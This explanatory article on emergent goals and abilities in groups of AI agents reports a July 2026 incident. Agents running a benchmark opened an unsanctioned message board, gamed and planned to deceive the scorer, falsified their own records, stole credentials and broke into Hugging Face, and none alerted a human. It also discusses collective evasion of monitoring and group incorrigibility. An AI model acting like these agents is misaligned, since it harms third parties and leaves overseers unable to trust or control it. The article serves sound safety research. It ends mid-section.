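# When interacting AI agents develop goals and abilities nobody gave them: conditions, robustness and speed

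## What it means for a group of AI agents to have its own goals or abilities

Emergent agency is the appearance, in a group of interacting AI systems, of goals or abilities that none of the systems has alone. The usual comparison is to insect colonies, where ants together form bridges and face predators that no ant could handle alone. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether a company or a nation can be an agent in its own right. The question became practical for AI once companies began to run language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to write and, increasingly, to operate software) in groups that share files and tools and sometimes interact with models belonging to someone else.

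*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the concepts in some detail. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a UK body that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the report. It lists emergent agency as one of seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail or do harm.

### Agents, groups and emergence

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards an objective. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), which compares current vocabulary with that of earlier AI research, notes that older definitions also require autonomy, responsiveness to the environment, initiative and social ability. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the border between an agent and an ordinary program is blurry, and they use the word "agent" for the more autonomous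 and goal-directed systems.

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. It can be a warehouse full of robots or two trading programs from rival firms that adjust to each other in a market. Some definitions exclude the trading programs because they assume that a designer brought the agents together to solve a problem. A swarm is a large multi-agent system made up of similar agents, with no fixed central controller.

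Behaviour is emergent when the group shows it, no member shows it alone, and it is more than the sum of what the members do. The last condition rules out accumulation, where a group does better only because more agents are trying. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent work on the same puzzle, and each has a 1% chance of solving it. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That is a large improvement on 1%, but the copies would do just as well with no contact at all.

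A termite mound, the standard example Hammond and colleagues use, is different. One termite cannot build a mound, but a colony builds one well. Ten thousand termites working in isolation could not build one either, because each insect's work depends on what the others have already put in place.

Real cases can be harder to sort. The same report describes an experiment in which a person splits a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer constraints. On one task, producing insecure computer code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues cite this as mere accumulation when they define emergence, but list it under emergent agency in their overview of case studies. Both labels have some merit. The pair can do what neither model does alone, which looks like a new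 ability, but the models never adapt to each other, and a person divides the task and combines the results. The source of the extra performance seems a better basis for choosing a label than its size.

### Abilities and goals are separate questions

A group capability is something the group can do that no member could do alone with the group's total resources. A hundred agents use roughly a hundred times as much computation as one, so if a single agent given the same total does equally well, the result is due to the extra computation and isn't a group capability.

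A group goal is an objective that predicts the group's behaviour well even though nobody gave it to any member. Hammond and colleagues point out that it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. They treat goals as independent of abilities. A group may consistently pursue a goal it is bad at achieving, or have a remarkable ability without any goal beyond those its operator gave it.

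Their hypothetical cases show the difference between a new capability and a new goal. In one, separate AI tools plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Joined together, they could repeatedly test and revise their results to design dangerous compounds, a task far beyond the scope of any one of them. That would be a new capability, but the objective could still come from the person who runs the system. In another, moderation bots on a social network are each instructed to raise user engagement or to filter out unwelcome content, and together they push users' political views in a consistent direction. No bot has a political objective, yet "shift opinion that way" might be the best short description of what the group does.

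To show that a group of agents has an ability of its own, a researcher compares the group with single agents on an equal budget. Showing that the group has a goal of its own requires changing the circumstances and checking whether it still heads for the same outcome.

### Dennett's rule

One could object to calling that outcome a goal, because it is not clear that a collection of programs can want anything. Hammond and colleagues respond with a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we should ascribe goals and intentions to a system only when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

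Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, uses a chess computer to explain the intentional stance. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, but this would be hopeless in practice. She could instead take the design stance and work through the program's instructions, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. She takes the intentional stance when she assumes that the machine will make the most rational move, given the aim of checkmate, the rules, and the information it has about the board. Dennett remarks that an opponent is free to reject this stance, but she can then expect to lose.

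Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for some goal and when other ways of predicting it are impractical. A thousand language-model agents exchanging messages easily meet the second condition, but the first is more of a problem. Dennett imagines unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet and argues that an observer could ascribe goals to them if natural selection had shaped them. Natural selection has also shaped termite colonies, but a group of AI agents that came into contact by accident last week may not have been shaped by any comparable process, however carefully developers trained each agent. The termite comparison therefore explains the concept of group goals better than it supports an expectation that AI groups will have them.

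Anyone who applies the rule commits to predictions that may turn out false. To say that a group of agents has the goal of obtaining more computing time is to predict that, if one route to it closes, the group will tend to take another. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious" because they depend on guesses about the system's goals and information, and on there being one best thing to do.

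In his definition, Dennett does not claim that such systems really have beliefs and desires, and he says the method works whatever the system is made of and whether or not it is conscious. So saying that a group of AI agents has a goal implies nothing about whether the group has experiences or whether an intention is represented somewhere inside it. It also does not settle who is to blame.

For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it. An engineer with complete records of every agent might predict a group's behavior well without mentioning a group goal, while an outsider who sees only its actions would need to assume one. If a company asks whether its agents "really" shared a goal, the answer on this view depends only on how well that assumption predicts their behavior, and for whom.

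### Keeping the rule from becoming empty

It is also too easy to attribute a goal to a group. Dennett observes that when somebody behaves unexpectedly, people first revise their view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. An observer of a loosely defined group could go on making such revisions forever. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which anything, even a brick, maximises a constant utility function (one that gives the same score whatever happens). Attributing that goal to something is never wrong, but it is useless for predicting behaviour.

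They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each of its members would keep the same policy regardless of changes elsewhere in the system.

One version of Dennett's rule for groups compares two models. The detailed model includes every member with its own objective, while the simple model replaces the group with one agent and one objective. The researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as a member's preferences, and makes the corresponding change in the simple one. If both models produce the same behaviour after every permitted change, the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one, and it makes sense to treat the group as an agent.

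A system can have a goal that none of its parts has, as in the actor-critic method, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so its objective is to maximise the critic's prediction. Neither part has the real reward as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the combined system is equivalent to a single agent that maximises the real reward.

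They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where Q is the world total and the coefficients a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose as the world total rises. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function of the same form. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicts the original levels.

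| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked by chance, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The baseline is weak, and the citizens are formulas rather than language models. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the exercise as a proof of concept. They attribute the poor result for the random dictator to the difficulty of learning how changes in citizens translate into changes in the country, so the result does not prove that no such translation exists. I would not discount the contrast between the rows, though.

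With the same countries and citizens, whether a country behaves like one agent depends on the rule that combines its citizens' votes. This is a reason to study how the outputs of agents in an AI group combine, as well as the agents themselves.

Some philosophers require more than successful prediction. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out Christian List's definition, under which an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company might meet this standard through its accounts, its strategy and its board. In a group of AI agents, the natural place to look for such states would be a shared record of findings and plans. List's standard is harder to meet than Dennett's rule, and harder to check because it requires evidence about the group's internal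 organisation. Dennett's rule requires only evidence about behaviour, so it is a more practical starting point but a weaker basis for conclusions about responsibility. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a formal framework for the further question of whether a group is integrated at all.

### Skills that single agents learn from others

AI researchers also use the word "emergent" for abilities unrelated to group agency. Some apply it to abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Others apply it to skills that a single agent learns because other agents are present, such as using tools, moving around or communicating. Hammond and colleagues distinguish these skills from emergent agency and attribute them to selection pressure, meaning that training rewards some behaviours more than others because other agents are present.

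An ability that one agent learned from interacting with others is easy to confuse with an ability that only the group has, since both appear only after agents interact. Separating the agents usually shows which it is. An agent that learned to bluff by playing against other bluffers can still bluff against a stranger, so the skill belongs to the agent. Mound-building disappears when the colony scatters, so it belongs to the group. Many cases will be mixed. The skill of sending a useful signal belongs to one agent, while what several agents achieve by exchanging signals may belong only to the group.

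The difference matters for safety testing. A developer can find a bluffing agent by examining it, and can then retrain it. But examining agents one at a time will not reveal an ability that exists only when they work together. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers were building and testing their systems in isolation.

### The research question

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, lists three open questions: under what conditions unexpected and undesirable goals and capabilities might emerge from multiple AI agents, how robust they are, and how quickly they can occur. Robustness concerns whether the behaviour persists when somebody replaces a model, removes some agents or changes the rules, while speed determines whether human overseers have time to notice and respond.

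The Foundation suggests comparing scenarios that differ in the degree of competition, the complementarity of the agents, their access to particular resources, and the features of the task. Complementarity is the degree to which agents supply skills, information or access that others lack. Comparisons are needed because a single incident usually combines several of these factors, and nobody can tell afterwards which mattered. The Foundation also wants results that generalise to large, complex systems of advanced agents, and expects this to be difficult.

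In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues could point to simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. But they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents such as those built on language models, and they described discussion of the subject as necessarily speculative. Candidates appeared in 2026. The most prominent are the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

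## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No other case of AI agents organising themselves without being asked has such detailed records.

Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. Wijk and two colleagues wrote one after reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI wrote the other, a technical report on its systems and how it had trained the models. Both rely heavily on the text each agent wrote while working through its task, so words such as "believed" and "wanted" below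 describe that text and what the agents then did.

### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from the program it attacks. The instructions allowed agents to reach the flag only through the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail.

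The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because agents cannot attack the program through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Even the low end of the estimate would make about 270 tasks impossible, so either the estimate is too high or some agents passed impossible tasks by a forbidden route. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

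From 7 July OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed computing environment), and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the later attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

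Agents in all of the sandboxes could install software from the same internal package service. The service did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice traces of the others, and the agents came to use it as a shared channel.

### Message boards before July

Agents had been using the service this way for two months. OpenAI reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

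In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the run, where they saw agents using the service as an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop it. Heavy traffic from the agents then brought the service down on 4 July. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, erasing the messages, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

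The evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, agents were writing to a new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 19 hours after the earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had started. The agents writing to the new board used a different feature of the service than earlier agents had. OpenAI had removed the old messages, but agents from the same research model still shared a service they could write to.

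Training probably contributed. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised their own communication channel, and training had then reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this history made a message board a more obvious idea to the July agents, though nobody had told them to build one.

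### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left an entry on the package service asking for ideas. It had discovered seven hours earlier that it could leave entries there where other agents would see them. Another board already existed, but this one soon became far more popular.

Agents that found it worked out how to reply almost immediately. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. The numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

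The agents began by asking questions and helping with one another's tasks. Within four hours, according to a reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, they had a method that would produce the correct flag for any task in the benchmark. As far as the investigators could establish, this was enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag.

The agents did not know this. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the record of everything an agent had done and reject a flag obtained by a forbidden route. So they set out to deceive the scorer, and over the following days much of their work on the board went into defeating a check that OpenAI had never set up. They also began calling any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find that moment in its record and disqualify it.

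### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It organised three lines of work: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, tampering with the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring.

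Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with it, though a sample this small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a sixth to almost half of the agents. The coordinator had great influence, but most assignments came from others, and the attack on Hugging Face went ahead under different leaders.

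Hundreds of agents working on the same files and servers can easily undo each other's work. To prevent this, the agents adopted a few fixed words. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and STOP or VETO to block an action, and an "owner" had the final say over a file or project.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file that a team needed had vanished and its owner did not answer. A teammate looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. But another agent proposed a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, far too little time for anyone to reply. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work, and some accused unknown colleagues of recklessness or malice.

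New conventions appeared as the board grew. By 9 July the list of messages had become unwieldy, and one agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used. A few hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea and told others how to use it, and the practice spread. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Agents responded by adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day 19 agents had signed 429 messages between them, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

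The agents could also be wrong as a group. They noticed that their sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and spent days trying to predict when. One agent had very little evidence when it told the others to prepare for a wave of resets at a particular hour, and no wave came. The group rejected several such theories as new reports arrived, but large waves around midnight on 11 July still surprised it.

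### Agents that put their own tasks at risk

Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them. For instance, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent had almost certainly failed its task.

The coordinator therefore assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers, mainly among agents with little budget left. One volunteer agreed, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the volunteer had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but concluded that fairness and the value to the group mattered more. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with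 the experiment.

Others clearly did. One agent agreed to test a way of forcing a reset, announced what it was about to try, and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning the whole board not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers believed that they were poisoned and so had little left to lose, which makes their choice look less like self-sacrifice. This explanation fits one agent less well, because it still had a very large budget unspent when it agreed to end its run early for the group, though it too was poisoned and reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero. The investigators could not determine how that experiment went. Some agents declined. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

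### From a passing score to Hugging Face

OpenAI had given each agent one aim, to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified flaw, and the agents' other aims developed from it. Agents whose tasks were impossible looked for another way to pass. They found one but expected the scorer to reject it, so they began to study the scorer. To learn more about it, they wanted records of earlier agents' attempts at similar tasks, some of which Hugging Face hosted in restricted datasets.

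On the morning of 9 July the board's founder came across one such dataset and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. A day later another agent found credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent broke far enough into Hugging Face's systems to read private data. A second agent repeated the method and shared it with the board.

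Many agents then left their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it and a few others began assigning the rest to separate parts of the attack. OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

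At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them, but do not know. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The incident therefore does not show whether or when the group would have stopped by itself.

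Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whose agents these were. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous system of AI agents, but could not identify the model. OpenAI linked the breach to one of its models on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before, and announced this on 21 July. The agents active on 19 July included copies of a different internal model. They found material that the earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator control there.

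The attack seems to have done little for the original aim. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs in its own test, but the agents it sent to check found no connection, and it appeared to lose interest. By then the attack accounted for most of the activity on the board. Almost every agent still described it as a way to get a passing score, but an observer who did not know about the benchmark might well have concluded that the group's goal was to gain control of Hugging Face.

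### Why they joined, and the few that refused

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. One agent could give several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
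| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Fortune (2026) gave a simpler account in July, reporting that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's August report still describes the break-in as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In their analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30% were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. But 89 out of 100 is too many to dismiss the simpler account, and the investigators had no time to check the classification in detail. They add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart,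 since an agent might want records of earlier attempts for either purpose.

Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One went ahead on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something the board could use. The investigators saw no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

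Only one agent in the report refused outright. It concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided to keep away. Another continued to use stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third found that it could send email from a compromised account, and asked the board whether it could use the account to ask a researcher for a dataset. One agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the stolen credentials, so it was apparently willing to break into a company even though it objected to deceiving a person.

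A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### Whether one agent could have done it

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, developed working tools for falsifying parts of their own records, and maintained shared access to the internet. They also learned something about how the scoring worked.

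That last result is supported by more than a guess about difficulty, because an agent stops running when it submits its work and so can never watch that work being scored. On the board, an agent about to submit could arrange for information about the scoring to reach others still running. The same applies to any experiment that ends the run of the agent performing it, since only another agent can then use the result.

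The investigators rely on their own judgement for the other milestones, and acknowledge that it is hard to know how difficult these were without further experiments. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. Some of their coordination may have distracted them from their aims.

It is too early to call any of this a group capability, because no one has compared the group with a single agent given the same total number of tokens. For a fair comparison, that agent would also need hundreds of successive runs and a notebook that persisted between them. It could then also sacrifice a run to an experiment and learn from the result. Since about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, the board may have contributed shared memory and expendable runs more than a mix of different abilities.

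The agents succeeded partly because many of them were searching for credentials and only one had to find them. Their number is a weaker explanation for how fast they moved after that, because each stage of the break-in used something another agent had posted.

### How far to trust the record

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that their report may therefore make the agents look better coordinated than they were. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

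At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified. Every instance the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and they might have missed more thorough falsification.

The transcripts seem to cover the board well. When the investigators searched them for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and identified an agent for six more. But OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts because the agent had used the board. They contain nothing about the tens of thousands of agents that never joined, so they cannot show what agents with the same impossible tasks did when they had no contact with others. OpenAI does report that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part.

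OpenAI also controlled the inquiry. It set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential material from the published text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR favours broader access for investigations of serious incidents, including letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

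The agents were working without the safeguards and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products. When OpenAI restored its products' instructions and software in preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. No outside group has confirmed that figure. If it is roughly right, the July numbers are a poor guide to how often customers' agents would behave this way.

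The independent investigation did not cover training, so the evidence that agents had learned to improvise channels comes from OpenAI alone. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many treated a stranger's message as an instruction, but the investigators had no mandate to follow this up. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of the behaviour came from contact between the agents, from habits they had already learned, or from the number of agents.

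## Three views of where unexpected group behaviour comes from

Researchers explain surprises like the July incident in three main ways. On the group-level view, contact between agents creates goals and abilities that nobody could find by testing the agents one at a time. On the adding-up view, a group does only what one would expect from its members' training, instructions and computing budget, multiplied by the number of members. On the environment view, the channels, rules and penalties around the agents mainly determine how they behave, and the same agents behave well or badly as these change.

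Many writers draw on more than one view, but the views lead to different practical advice. A developer could test whole groups, fix the model the agents run on, or redesign the setting they work in.

### The group-level view

A language model often seems safe because it lacks something, such as long-term memory or skill outside one field. Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents can supply what is missing, so the group may not have the same limits as its members. They also suggest how a group could come to protect itself. If its agents depend on one another to finish their work, keeping them all running may serve the group, even if no single agent tries to avoid being switched off. AI agents have advantages over termites here, since they can copy themselves, share information easily and update their behaviour.

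In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety is "often non-compositional". A property is compositional if a group has it whenever all its members do. Lightness is not compositional, because a wall of light bricks can be heavy. Anderson argues that the same is true of many safety properties, including corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible together, and a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

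His clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to split the work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the pieces were part of one campaign. This is good evidence that checks on single agents can miss what a group is doing, but poor evidence that groups form their own goals, because people chose the target and set up the division of labour.

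*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the group-level view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. The Google DeepMind researchers think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of them generally intelligent alone. Their argument is partly economic. They say few customers need the best and most expensive model for every task, so most will buy cheaper specialists, and shared communication protocols will let those specialists find and hire one another.

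Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The researchers say that the system has an ability none of its members has. That is true of these four agents, but each lacks tools that its owner could provide. A single agent with all the tools might write an equally good report, in which case this wouldn't be a group capability in the strict sense. Their argument is stronger for limits that are harder to remove, such as the amount of text a model can take in at once.

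They make a stronger claim about goals than most. Following the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, they suggest that groups of AI agents, like corporations, may have "representational and motivational states distinct from those of their constituents". They also describe an alternative in which the agents never form a unit and behave more like traders in a market. Prices combine what each trader knows, and the market can do things that no single trader could.

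Tomašev and colleagues offer arguments but no experiment, and they say their framework is meant for a future network of agents. Others at Google DeepMind share the concern. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents among four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in grants with several partners. It warns that collective abilities "can emerge suddenly" while most safety evaluations still test models in isolation.

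### Drexler's middle position

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts this view's claims about abilities but rejects most of its claims about goals. He expects general intelligence to come from a large system of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones, so the whole system could eventually do almost anything, but this would not make it an agent with goals of its own.

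One of his reasons is that there is no single correct way to combine many agents' preferences into one set. Game theory also shows that rational agents can settle on an outcome even when another would leave some of them better off and none worse off. In addition, people can ask one member of a group about another, or have one member criticise another's proposals, which they can't do with a single agent.

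Drexler expects large systems to drift towards acquiring resources and improving technology, because many of their parts have local reasons to do so. He calls these drifts tropisms, after the biological term for a plant's growth towards light. He argues that calling them a "will" would be like saying an economy has one. When oil becomes scarce, an economy shifts to other fuels because thousands of firms respond to prices, without a master plan.

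Drexler concedes that talk of a will might still be a useful perspective, and Dennett's rule requires little more than that. So Drexler and the group-level writers disagree more about whether anything in the group plans the direction of its behaviour than about whether that behaviour can have a direction.

Drexler thinks it should be easy to prevent AI systems from colluding. He lists conditions that make collusion more likely:

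- There are few actors.
- The plan works even if some of them refuse.
- The actors are similar.
- They make repeated decisions and can see what the others do.
- They all know these things.

He was writing about systems that answer questions and check one another's answers, but his list fits the July incident well. The agents were mostly copies of one model, they could read each other's messages for days, and the attack went ahead without those that declined. Of the conditions he lists, only the number of agents should have made the attack harder.

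Drexler relied on diversity to prevent collusion, but this part of his account is dated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the post's author the impression that each task would have its own model, trained from scratch. Services that run on the same few models are likely to be much more alike than services with separate models.

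### The adding-up view

The case for the adding-up view combines separate findings about shared training, correlated choices, computing effort and human instructions. Several of the people who reported these findings favour one of the other views, so the combined case is not any one author's position.

Agents share training because only a few companies can afford to build a leading model. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models and to share those models' flaws and biases.

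Agents built this way can appear to coordinate when they have not communicated. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls individual agents "low variance", because agents with the same model, software and context tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of its trials, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their shared code the same name, which could easily look like an agreement to someone who saw only the result.

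Misbehaviour can also be correlated, and Anderson describes two ways many agents might start misbehaving together. Ideas can spread through contact between agents, or many agents can respond in the same way to the same trigger, such as a misleading passage in a file they all read. The second route requires no interaction, though it could look like a conspiracy from outside.

The evidence on computing effort concerns whether groups achieve enough to justify it. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that a Google DeepMind study from late 2025, not yet peer-reviewed, suggests that a team of agents often does worse than one agent working alone. Anthropic found that a coordinated swarm and a set of isolated agents discovered security flaws at comparable rates per token when they searched the same code. Anderson accepts this result but doubts that it applies to real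 attacks, where working in parallel lets attackers do more before defenders respond.

Human instructions matter most in disputes about goals. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) that no existing software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. They don't hold the adding-up view, since they define emergent behaviour as something that cannot be deduced from the behaviour of single components. But their remark suggests that defenders of the view should check whether a goal nobody gave the group is a step towards one that somebody did give it.

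Groups can still cause harm under the adding-up view. Hammond and colleagues had the model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles, then answer the same factual questions about each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% initially to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An average loss of about 6% of the remaining accuracy per rewrite is enough to produce this drop. The later damage was only the same small fault repeated, but someone who tested a single rewrite might not have been alarmed by it.

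The view explains division of labour less well. Similarity explains why agents do the same thing, but in July copies of one model took on different roles, such as coordinator, recruiter and volunteer. A defender can reasonably reply that each copy had read different messages and had a different budget, but then the explanation rests partly on the other agents' messages.

The view is also too easy to apply after the fact. Training data and training methods are so varied that almost any surprising behaviour will resemble some habit a model could have learned. The view explains the behaviour only if its proponents name the habit and show that a single agent has it.

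### The environment view

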